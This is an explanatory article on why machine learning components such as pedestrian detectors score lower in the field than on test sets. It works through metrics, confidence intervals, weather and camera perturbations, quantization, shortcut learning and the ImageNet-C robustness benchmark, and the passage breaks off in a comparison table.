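# Why machine learning components perform worse in use than their test figures suggest, and how to measure performance across conditions

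## What does an accuracy figure for a machine learning component state?

A machine learning component is a trained model that does one job inside a larger system. A typical example is the pedestrian detector in a car with automatic emergency braking, which takes in camera images and reports whether and where people appear in them. Other software uses those reports to decide when to brake. Developers collect images, pay people to mark the pedestrians in them, and adjust the model until its reports match the marks, without writing rules for what a person looks like.

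Since there are no rules to inspect, developers mostly judge such a component by trying it out. They hold back some of the marked images as a test set, run the finished model on them and count how often it is right. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a safety consultancy's study for the UK nuclear regulator, lists this black-box testing among the few ways to probe a trained model. Buyers are usually given a point figure, a single number such as 95% accuracy that summarises performance over the whole test set.

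In use, the detector has to work in rain and darkness, with dirty lenses and replacement cameras, and its performance can fall well below the point figure even if the testers made no mistake.

### Four outcomes and the figures built from them

The simplest way to score a pedestrian detector is to have it classify each image as containing a pedestrian or not, then compare its answer with the correct one. There are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented figures for a test set of 10,000 images.

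| | Detector reports a pedestrian | Detector reports none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian present (2,000 images) | 1,700 true positives | 300 false negatives (misses) |
| No pedestrian (8,000 images) | 150 false positives (false alarms) | 7,850 true negatives |

The usual figures are all ratios of these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct: (1,700 + 7,850) / 10,000 = 95.5%.
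- Recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds: 1,700 / 2,000 = 85%.
- Precision is the share of its positive reports that are correct: 1,700 / 1,850 = 91.9%.
- The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of pedestrian-free images that set it off: 150 / 8,000 = 1.9%.

So a detector with 95.5% accuracy can miss the pedestrian in 15% of the images that contain one. A second detector with 50 misses and 400 false alarms would have the same accuracy, but a recall of 97.5% and a precision of 83%. Most pedestrians would prefer the second detector because it misses fewer of them, though it would cause more needless braking. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case: if a phenomenon occurs in 1% of inputs, a model that always answers "no" is 99% accurate, but its recall is zero.

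Some safety requirements nevertheless specify accuracy. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) give the example of requiring a component to identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. They also warn that relying too heavily on a single measure tends to produce systems that pass their acceptance tests and then behave in unintended ways.

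Recall uses only the top row of the table and the false alarm rate only the bottom row, so neither depends on how common pedestrians are. Precision and accuracy use both rows, so they change with the share of images that contain a pedestrian. Suppose the first detector moves to country roads, where only 2% of images contain a pedestrian, and keeps its recall and false alarm rate. In 10,000 images it finds the pedestrian in 170 of the 200 that contain one and raises about 184 false alarms. Its precision falls from 92% to 48%, while its accuracy rises to 97.9%.

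Each of these numbers also depends on a threshold. The detector attaches a confidence score to each report, and developers choose the threshold above which a score counts as a "yes". With a lower threshold, the detector finds more pedestrians but also raises more false alarms. Researchers who compare detectors often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting average precision, which is roughly the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. Average precision is useful for ranking models, but a car runs at one threshold, and Bloomfield and colleagues argue that precision and recall at that threshold are more relevant to a safety argument. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), work on detection in bad weather still usually reports average precision.

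Real detectors draw a box around each person, which complicates the counting. A box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the total area the two cover. True negatives can't be counted meaningfully, because any image has endless places where there is rightly no box. *Defect Detection in Photolithographic Patterns Using Deep Learning Models* (2025) therefore advises against any metric that relies on true negatives, which rules out accuracy. Researchers who work on pedestrian detection mostly use the log-average miss rate instead. This is the geometric mean of the miss rate (one minus recall) at nine threshold settings, which give between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image.

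Even then, somebody has to decide which pedestrians to include in the test. The standard "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, a common benchmark of street scenes, leaves out people who are under 50 pixels tall or less than 65% visible. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can exclude a person standing directly in front of the car. One detector in its overview, F2DNet, has a log-average miss rate of 8.7% on the reasonable subset and 32.6% on people who are less than 65% visible. The yes/no version of the task keeps the arithmetic simple but hides such choices, which do not affect the argument about accuracy.

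### What the test result estimates

Nobody buys a detector for its performance on 10,000 old images. The test result matters as an estimate for images that the detector has not met yet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write out the assumption behind this estimate. Suppose some source *D* produces pairs of an image *x* and its correct answer *y*. What one would like to know is the probability that the model *f* gets a fresh pair wrong:

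$$L_D(f) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x) \neq y\,]$$

Testers cannot observe *D* directly, so they take a sample *S* from it and use the share of errors in the sample, *L_S(f)*, in place of *L_D(f)*. If the test images are independent draws from *D* and nobody has tuned the model to them, *L_S(f)* equals *L_D(f)* on average. "95.5% accuracy" therefore means roughly that the detector should be right on about 95.5% of further images drawn independently from the same source as the test set.

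For a pedestrian detector, "the same source" means whatever mixture of streets, seasons, hours, cameras and image processing produced the test images. Developers often make the test set by splitting one dataset into training and test parts. Adelard accepts a good score on such a split as evidence that the model fits the data, but not as evidence that it will behave as intended when deployed, because any gap in the original dataset ends up in both parts. If the cameras never ran in snow, the test score doesn't measure performance in snow. Sahu and Carlan (2024) also warn, in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, that test sets in automated driving may be biased or contain too few of the scenarios where a failure would be dangerous.

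NIST's *New Report*, published by the US standards agency in February 2026, makes a related distinction in testing language models. It separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact items in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar items). Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because the choice of items adds uncertainty. Neither measures performance on items unlike those in the test.

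### What a confidence interval covers

A second sample from the same source would give a slightly different score. A confidence interval puts a size on that scatter. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent images, the textbook approximation to the 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

With *p* = 0.955 and *n* = 10,000 this comes to about ±0.4 percentage points. The width shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many images. Small tests leave a lot of room. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), a study of autism classification from brain scans, examines a reported 95.0% on 60 test subjects, which would mean 57 correct answers. One more error would have made it 93.3%, and the 95% interval runs from 86.3% to 98.3%. (That calculation uses the Wilson formula, which behaves better than the textbook one when *n* is small or *p* is close to 1.)

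Confidence intervals are worth having. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires them from companies that submit AI-enabled medical devices for approval. The paper explains that an interval measures how much the estimate would vary across different test sets from the same population. The formula assumes that the test examples are independent, so it gives too narrow an interval for ten thousand frames from a handful of drives, because those frames resemble one another. Even a correctly computed interval covers only sampling error.

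In a real case with almost the same numbers, a model's accuracy on new pictures fell well below the interval from its original test. CIFAR-10 is a widely used benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set of about 2,000 pictures for it. They took the pictures from the same larger collection as the originals, matched the original proportions of keywords and followed the original labelling instructions. One model, a DenseNet, scored 95.5% on the original 10,000 test pictures, with an interval from 95.1% to 95.9%. On the new pictures it scored 87.6%, with an interval from 86.1% to 89.0%.

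Call the new test set *S′* and the source it came from *D′*. In their 2019 paper, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the old and the new error rate into three parts, which add up to the whole:

- The adaptivity gap, *L_S* − *L_D*, arises when developers tune their models on the test set, so that the old score flatters them.
- The distribution gap, *L_D* − *L_D′*, is there because the two sources are not quite the same.
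- Sampling error, *L_D′* − *L_S′*, is the luck of the draw in picking the new images.

Only sampling error is due purely to chance, and with 10,000 test images it is at most one percentage point at 95% confidence. The distribution gap is systematic, so collecting more images of the same kind does not shrink it.

Researchers disagree about how much of such a drop to blame on the models. On ImageNet, a larger benchmark, Recht and colleagues found drops of 11 to 14 points. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, attributed most of an 11.7-point drop to a statistical bias in how the new images had been matched to the old ones, and left about 3.6 points unexplained. This dispute matters less than it might seem for someone reading the original score. A team that went to great lengths to copy the source still got a test set on which scores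 moved by many times the width of the interval, and nobody takes comparable care to make the conditions of use resemble the test data.

### One detector, two mixes of weather

Changed conditions can lower a score by simple arithmetic. Sort the images into operating conditions, that is, combinations of circumstances under which testers measure performance separately, such as rain at night. (Some papers call them situations.) If every image belongs to exactly one condition, then

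**overall accuracy = sum over conditions of (share of use × accuracy in that condition)**

This is arithmetic and assumes nothing about the model. A point figure depends on the detector's accuracy in each condition and on each condition's share of the test images, which is determined by whoever collected them. In the following invented example, the test images come mostly from fine days, but the car is then used somewhere wetter and darker. "Night" means dry, clear nights, so that the conditions don't overlap.

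| Condition | Accuracy | Share of test images | Share of field images | Errors per 10,000 test images | Errors per 10,000 field images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 0.97 | 90% | 60% | 270 | 180 |
| Rain | 0.90 | 5% | 20% | 50 | 200 |
| Night | 0.80 | 4% | 15% | 80 | 300 |
| Fog | 0.55 | 1% | 5% | 45 | 225 |
| All | | 100% | 100% | 445 | 905 |

In the test, overall accuracy is 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.55 = 0.956. In the field, it is 0.60 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.910. The error rate roughly doubles, although the model is unchanged and its accuracy in each kind of weather is the same. With 10,000 test images, the interval around 0.956 is again ±0.4 points, but the field result is 4.6 points lower than 0.956.

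The share of errors in each weather condition also differs between the test and the field. In the test, 61% of errors occur in clear weather, so a developer who set priorities by error count would start there. In the field, clear weather accounts for 20% of errors, and fog accounts for 25%, though 5% of the images show fog.

The example is invented, including its assumption that fog reduces accuracy most. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares driving in clear weather, in fog, in rain and at night, and finds night the hardest, with large vehicles still detectable in fog. The small number of fog images in the example is realistic, though. One per cent of 10,000 images is 100, and *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports that Foggy Driving, a test set of real fog scenes, has 101. With so few images, the interval around the accuracy in fog is wide.

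A buyer who knows the detector's accuracy in each of the four conditions, but not how often each condition will occur, can conclude only that its average accuracy in use will be between the lowest figure, 0.55, and the highest, 0.97. A buyer can't work out even this range from the overall figure of 0.956, because a detector that scored 0.956 in all four conditions would have the same overall figure and lose no accuracy on wetter roads. If a car spends one evening in fog, its detector's accuracy is 0.55 for that evening, whatever the average over the year.

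The identity also works for other figures, but the weights change. For recall, the weights are each condition's share of the pedestrians, not of the images. For precision, they are each condition's share of the positive reports. Those shares depend on the detector itself, so precision is harder to recalculate for a different mix of conditions. The example also assumes that "fog" means the same thing in the test and in the field. If the test fog was thin mist and the field fog is dense, the 0.55 is wrong as well as the weights.

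### Terms for what changes in use

A *perturbation* is a change to the input or its processing during use that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Fog, motion blur, a dirty lens and heavier image compression are perturbations because the pedestrian is still there. *Severity* is the strength of a perturbation on a stated scale, such as visibility in metres. When software applies an artificial perturbation to test data, such as computed fog over a clear photograph, the result is a *corruption*.

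These natural perturbations differ from adversarial inputs, which an attacker crafts to make a model fail, for instance by altering pixels too slightly for a person to notice. An evaluator can weight the effect of fog by how often fog occurs. An attacker searches for the most harmful input, so an average over ordinary conditions is of little use for predicting performance under attack. Adversarial inputs have a large literature of their own, and the measurements discussed here concern natural perturbations.

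*Distribution shift* is the wider term for any difference between the mix of inputs in testing and the mix in use. Perturbations can cause it, but so can a move to a district with more schoolchildren, even though the images are as sharp as before. *Robustness quantification* (2025) uses the term for a difference between training data and test data, and notes that people often ignore the problem by tacitly assuming that the two distributions are equal. For a component already in service, the relevant difference is between the test data and the inputs in use.

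*Robustness* is how well a component maintains its performance when perturbations alter its inputs. Hawkins and colleagues want separate requirements for performance and robustness. Their robustness requirements cover both environmental conditions, such as flooded roads, and faults in the system itself, such as a failing sensor.

The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of operating conditions in which a system is meant to work. The term comes from driving automation, where the standard SAE J3016, as Sahu and Carlan quote it, mentions restrictions of environment, geography and time of day. The *operational profile* is how often each of those conditions occurs in use. In the weather table, the ODD determines the rows, and the operational profile is the column of field shares. Usage of these terms varies. Adelard's glossary, for example, treats the distribution of input values as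 part of the ODD.

A *performance profile* states performance separately for each operating condition or severity, together with its uncertainty. The accuracy column of the weather table would be a performance profile if each entry had an uncertainty interval. Combining a performance profile with an operational profile gives an overall figure for any mix of conditions. A performance profile can also inform the design of a *run-time monitor*, which watches a deployed component and signals when its output should not be trusted, for example because the fog has become too thick.

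The term "performance profile" also refers to two kinds of curve that are unrelated to operating conditions. In mathematical optimisation, the curve compares solvers by the share of benchmark problems each one solves within a given multiple of the fastest solver's time. In reinforcement learning, it shows the share of training runs that score above each threshold.

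## Why does performance fall when inputs are perturbed in use?

Light from a pedestrian passes through air and a lens to a sensor, and several pieces of software process the sensor's output before it reaches the detector. Every stage can change the image, even if the pedestrian stands still. Some changes destroy so much information that no model could give the right answer. Others leave an image that a person can still read easily, but the detector fails because it relied on a detail that changed.

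| Stage | What can change in use |
| --- | --- |
| Scene | Rain, fog, snow, darkness, glare |
| Lens and housing | Water drops, dirt, ice, condensation, scratches, poor focus |
| Image sensor | Noise, dead pixels, stripes, a faulty colour filter |
| Camera's image processor | Colour correction, noise reduction, sharpening |
| Storage and transfer | Compression format and quality |
| Preparation for the model | Decoding, cropping, resizing, colour conversion |
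| Model calculation | Lower numerical precision, different versions of an operation, flipped bits |
| Output | Rounding, rules for placing and filtering boxes |

### Weather, lens and sensor

Rain degrades a camera's image both in the air and on the lens. In *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026), researchers in Linz recorded a pedestrian with a car's camera for 100 seconds in each of three conditions. A small detector found the pedestrian in 100% of frames in dry weather, 8.3% in rain, and 41.6% in rain with a jet of air blowing drops off the lens. The jet doesn't affect the rain between the car and the pedestrian, so water on the lens probably caused the detector to miss the pedestrian in at least a third of the frames. A few minutes of recording are weak evidence about rain in general, but they show that a wet lens can greatly reduce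 detection.

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, listed how each part of a car camera can fail. They then simulated most of these failures on street photographs and ran six car detectors on the results. On clean photographs, average precision was between 86% and 90%. At one level of blur, no detector got above 60%, although a person could still make out the cars. When they added the colour fringes that a camera normally corrects, one detector fell from 87% to 23% at the milder of two settings. But 500 dead pixels lowered average precision by at most four points, and most of the dirt and scratches did little harm.

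These losses depend on the strength chosen for each failure. In the benchmark, a detection also counts only if its box overlaps the true one by at least 70%, so some of the "missed" cars may have been detected with a badly placed box. The ranking is still useful, because few people would guess that colour fringes are so much worse than hundreds of dead pixels.

### Compression, decoding and resizing

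Before a picture reaches the detector, the camera's image signal processor adjusts the colours and removes noise, and software may then compress the picture. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) measured how much these steps matter. They mounted five phones in front of a screen in a darkened room, showed them all the same pictures of bottles and bags, and ran one image classifier on every photograph. Accuracy was similar across the phones, between 59% and 64%. But for 14–17% of the pictures, the classifier was right on at least one phone's photograph and wrong on another's.

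The authors then varied one step at a time, using raw photographs from two of the phones:

- Two programs for processing raw images, which stood in for different image signal processors, led to conflicting answers on 14% of pictures.
- Four file formats led to conflicts on 9.7%.
- Three JPEG quality levels led to conflicts on 7.6%, while accuracy stayed between 54.0% and 54.5%.

A separate test ran identical picture files on five phones with different processors and found conflicts on only 0.64% of the files. Even these disappeared when PNG files replaced the JPEG files, so the cause was the phones' JPEG decoders. The JPEG standard doesn't require decoders to produce identical pixels, as *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) points out.

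Some of this disagreement has little to do with the devices. The classifier gave its top labels nearly equal scores on many of the disputed pictures, and two photographs taken about a second apart on the same phone could get different labels. Still, a new camera can change which pedestrians a detector misses without changing its accuracy.

*SysNoise* (2023) measured a wider range of mismatches by training models with one set of software choices and testing them with others that are common on deployment hardware. The table shows the points lost by a classifier that started at 76.4% accuracy and by a detector that started at a mean average precision of 37.4 (average precision averaged over object classes and overlap requirements).

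| Mismatch between training and use | Classifier (ResNet-50) | Detector (Faster R-CNN) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG decoder | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Resizing method, worst case | 1.69 | 3.15 |
| Colour conversion | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Rounding sizes up instead of down inside the network | 1.24 | 3.14 |
| Method of enlarging intermediate results | n/a | 1.66 |
| 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers | 0.06 | 0.10 |
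| One-pixel difference in calculating boxes | n/a | 2.39 |
| All together | 3.95 | 10.67 |

The pixel differences are too small to see in print without amplification. For both models, the loss from all the mismatches together is close to the sum of the losses from each one alone. A team that accepts each mismatch because it lowers the score by only a point or two can therefore end up with a detector that has lost over a quarter of its score.

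Resizing can do much more damage when the new images have a different shape. Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, took a model trained on hospital ultrasound images, which are wider than they are high, and ran it on images from a cheap handheld probe, which are higher than they are wide. Squeezing these into the expected format compressed the baby's head about 2.3-fold along one axis, and the average error was 49 mm on heads that average 312 mm. With the proportions preserved, the same model's error on the same images was 16 mm. There were only 18 cases, but a threefold difference from one line of preparation code is hard to dismiss. (The error on hospital images was 2.3 mm. Part of the remaining gap arose because the reference measurements for the handheld images came from different equipment.)

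*Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) concludes that developers should treat the input pipeline as part of the model's execution environment. This also applies to sound, because a recording device that clips loud peaks produces a different signal from the one the developers validated.

### Reduced precision and hardware faults

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, distinguishes between an *algorithm* and a *computation* in its guidance on autonomous systems. The algorithm is the trained model as a procedure, and the computation is its physical embodiment, including the supporting software and hardware. When developers test a car's model on their own machines, they may use the same algorithm as the car but a different computation.

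One common difference is numerical precision. Developers usually train models with 32-bit numbers, then convert them to 16-bit numbers or 8-bit integers to run faster on small devices. Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, converted five sizes of a current object detector. The 16-bit models lost practically no mean average precision. The fastest 8-bit versions lost between 3 and 7 points, and the smallest model lost the most, falling from 40.5 to 33.3.

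That is far more than the 0.1 points in *SysNoise*, so the loss evidently depends on the network and the conversion tool. *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator* (2026) also finds that some network designs are much more vulnerable to 8-bit conversion than others, and that further training can recover much of the loss. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026) reports that even 16-bit numbers break some large general-purpose vision models on small devices, unless developers keep 32-bit numbers for the affected part of the calculation.

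Reduced precision can also make a model more sensitive to other perturbations. When Karimov and colleagues added light noise to the images, the medium-sized detector lost 13.3% of its score at full precision and 17.2% in 8-bit form. Reduced precision did not increase the loss from blur. A developer who compares the two versions only on clean images will miss the extra loss under noise.

Hardware faults are a rarer cause of poor performance. Cosmic radiation, tiny transistors and low voltage can all flip bits in memory. According to *PHOENIX* (2026), the program may then be unaffected, crash, or silently continue with corrupted data. Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, flipped random bits in two small image classifiers while they were running. The networks tolerated some faults,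 but with more flips their accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The 32-bit parts of the calculation were more sensitive than the 8-bit parts because they usually hold numbers much smaller than their maximum, so a flip in an unused high-order bit makes a small number enormous.

This simulation flipped bits one at a time. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated a graphics processor in much more detail and found that most bit-flip errors change more than one bit and that the errors follow patterns. Flipping single bits at random is therefore a convenient test, but it imitates a failing chip poorly.

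### Lost information and fragile cues

When a detector misses a pedestrian in a perturbed image, the remedy depends on whether the image still shows the pedestrian. If a water drop on the lens covers the pedestrian, retraining the detector on such images won't recover the missing information. The car needs a cleaner lens or a second sensor, or it has to slow down. If the pedestrian is still visible, better training or image processing may be enough.

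One way to check whether a perturbed image still contains the information the model needs is to show it to a person. This works reasonably well, though people also miss things, and a model can sometimes use a faint signal that a person can't. Another way is to apply a fixed correction to the image. Such a correction can't add information about the scene, so if performance recovers, the perturbed image still contained the information.

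*Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) describes a camera on a small circuit board that produced images with a narrow range of greys, a condition absent from the network's training data. On dashcam frames degraded to the same low contrast, accuracy fell to 47.7% in one test and 67.0% in another. Stretching the greys to fill the normal range raised accuracy to about 78% in both.

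A third way is to train a model on the altered images. *SysNoise* does this for resizing. A ResNet-50 scored 76.6% with the resizing method used in its training and 72.2% with a cruder method. The same network trained with the cruder method scored 76.0% on images resized that way. So only about 0.6 of the 4.4 points lost came from poorer images, and the rest came from the first model's unfamiliarity with the cruder method.

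Many perturbations both make inputs unlike the training data and remove information from them. Thin fog mostly lowers contrast, which software can restore. In dense fog, the remaining contrast of a distant pedestrian is smaller than the sensor's noise, and stretching it amplifies the noise as well. The same detector may therefore fail at moderate severity because it wasn't trained on similar images, and at high severity because the image no longer contains enough information.

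### Shortcut learning

A model can fail on an image that a person finds easy because it learns whatever separates the training examples, which may not be what its developers had in mind. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails under different conditions.

In one toy example, a network learns to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer indicated which shape was shown, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the stars appeared but nothing useful about their shape.

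The authors also describe real cases. Image classifiers that recognise cows on grass can fail when the cow is on a beach. One model detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and used the rate of pneumonia there to make its predictions.

A perturbation can remove a shortcut cue without changing the object, as when snow covers the grass around a cow. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because a larger set of cow photographs will also mostly show cows on grass.

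### Texture, shape and fine detail

The best-known experiment on what image classifiers rely on compares shape with texture. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed these to people and to four networks trained on the ImageNet benchmark. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, one of the four networks.

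ResNet-50 was then retrained on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that surface texture was no longer a reliable clue. Its share of shape answers rose to 81%, and it became more robust to almost every distortion tested, except blur. The same network design could thus learn more robust cues when the training data made easier ones unreliable.

Later researchers have disputed that texture was the cause. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) found that the mixed pictures contained far more texture than shape, partly because the texture also filled the background. Making the background white weakened the preference for texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add that people answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

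Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of testing pictures in which two cues conflict. They smoothed away texture, or cut each picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys all but the smallest pieces of outline. The figures below are accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Texture smoothed | Tiles shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
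| People | 98% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
| CLIP (a transformer trained on pictures with captions) | 95% | 76% |

On this evidence, the older networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning small parts of outlines, and less on texture. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy on pictures that people still mostly recognised. The better results of newer models are encouraging, but according to the paper, modern training already includes some tile-like damage to pictures, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement.

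The fragile cue also varies by field. In the same study, networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for satellite images more on texture. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that in fields where texture matters most, networks base most decisions on a few coarse patterns, although finer detail predicts better. A perturbation that is harmless to a street-scene detector may therefore harm a tissue classifier.

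### Why a held-out split cannot reveal these weaknesses

Suppose that detector *f* uses the intended cues and detector *g* uses a shortcut, and that both give the same answer on every image that the source *D* can produce. If the car then meets images from another source *D′*, where the shortcut cue is missing, we can have

$$L_D(f) = L_D(g) \quad\text{but}\quad L_{D'}(f) < L_{D'}(g)$$

where *L* is again the error rate. A held-out split is a sample from *D*. A larger one would estimate the left-hand side more precisely and still say nothing about the right-hand side. In the toy example, a network could tell stars from moons by shape, by position or by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), and all three rules would pass the held-out test. To rule out pixel counting, the testers have to vary the sizes, and to rule out position they have to move the objects.

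The ultrasound study unintentionally showed how a test set can miss a problem. Every hospital image already had the proportions that the network expected, so squeezing an image to fit gave the same result as preserving its proportions. The error tripled on the handheld probe, and testing on more held-out hospital images could not have revealed this.

*An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) reports a similar result. Moving models to phones and browsers and reducing their precision barely changed accuracy on the original test data. But accuracy fell significantly for all the reduced-precision models on inputs generated to bring out differences between the versions. Inputs chosen this way exaggerate the loss to expect in use, but they revealed a problem that the original test data barely showed.

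Adelard therefore wants the final test data to represent the items of concern, even if that means a different mix from the training set.

### What perturbation does to precision when positives are rare

Test sets often contain many more positive cases than the field does, and this can hide the effect of a perturbation on precision. Let *π* be the share of images that contain a pedestrian, *R* the recall and *F* the false alarm rate. Then

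$$\text{accuracy} = \pi R + (1-\pi)(1-F)$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

A hypothetical detector has a recall of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, but a perturbation such as fog cuts its recall to 0.70 and doubles its false alarm rate to 0.10. The initial recall is slightly generous, since the detectors in *AegisBench* (2026) find between 75% and 89% of the people in clean aerial rescue images. The table gives the results for 10,000 images.

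| Pedestrians in | Input | Found | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of images | Clean | 4,500 | 500 | 250 | 0.925 | 0.95 |
| 50% of images | Perturbed | 3,500 | 1,500 | 500 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5% of images | Clean | 450 | 50 | 475 | 0.948 | 0.49 |
| 5% of images | Perturbed | 350 | 150 | 950 | 0.89 | 0.27 |

When pedestrians are rarer, accuracy rises slightly and precision halves, as in the earlier move to country roads. After the perturbation, accuracy in the field is still 0.89, but a detector that never reports a pedestrian would score 0.95. The number of missed pedestrians has tripled, and almost three out of four reports are false.

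The formula for precision is easier to follow as odds, that is, as correct reports per false alarm:

$$\frac{\text{correct reports}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{R}{F}$$

The perturbation reduces *R*/*F* from 18 to 7. With equal numbers of positive and negative images, the detector still makes seven correct reports for each false alarm. With 5% positives, both ratios are divided by 19, so the detector goes from about one correct report per false alarm to about one for every three false alarms. A team that tests in fog with a balanced test set will see precision fall from 0.95 to 0.88 and may well accept that. To estimate the precision drivers will experience, the team has to measure recall and the false alarm rate in fog, then apply the share of images expected to contain pedestrians on foggy roads.

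## How large are the drops that have been measured?

The drop in recall from 0.90 to 0.70 in the last example was invented. Measured drops range from zero to nine tenths of the score, even for a single detector in a single study. Most of that range comes from differences in conditions, but some comes from how researchers calculate a drop.

### ImageNet-C and its error score

The best-known robustness test for image classifiers is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation pictures of the ImageNet benchmark and had software damage them in 15 ways:

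- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- Digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes in five severities, so every picture has 75 damaged versions. The severities are steps on a scale from 1 to 5 and have no physical unit. Developers are supposed to keep these corruptions out of the training data, because the benchmark is meant to show how a model copes with damage it hasn't seen before. (How well computed fog stands in for real fog is a separate question.)

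Some corruptions are much harder than others. To put them on a common footing, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If *E* is the error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better.

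ResNet-50, a network from 2015, has an mCE of 76.7%, which means that it makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on damaged pictures. On clean pictures it makes only 55% as many (an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%), so the newer design helped less on damaged pictures. The benefit also depends on the type of damage. ResNet-50 makes 57% as many errors as AlexNet under changed brightness, but 89% as many under frosted-glass blur.

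The network with the lower error on clean pictures doesn't always do better on corrupted ones. A smaller network, ResNet-18, has a higher clean error than the older VGG-19 (30.2% against 27.6%) but a lower mCE (84.7% against 88.9%).

A network can have a good mCE just because it started from a low error rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculate a relative score, which counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

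$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

On this measure, networks barely improved from AlexNet to the ResNets, and if anything got slightly worse. The newer networks were more accurate on damaged pictures mainly because they were more accurate on all pictures.

Neither score predicts accuracy in any particular place. The paper defines corruption robustness as expected accuracy when each corruption occurs as often as it does in the real world, but the benchmark gives all 15 types equal weight. For a camera in a tunnel, for example, that gives snow too much weight, because little snow appears there.

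The same paper introduced a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, in which a picture tilts, slides or brightens slightly from frame to frame. It measures how often the model's answer changes, whether or not the answer was right. This is similar to the disagreement between phones that Cidon and colleagues measured. A network's rank on ImageNet-P can differ from its rank on ImageNet-C.

### Points, percentages and multiples

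The difference between mCE and the relative score is one example of a wider problem. Suppose that an older and a newer classifier, with clean accuracies close to those of AlexNet and ResNet-50, both lose 36 percentage points of accuracy under some corruption.

| | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost | Errors multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
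| Older | 56% | 20% | 36 | 64% | 1.8 |
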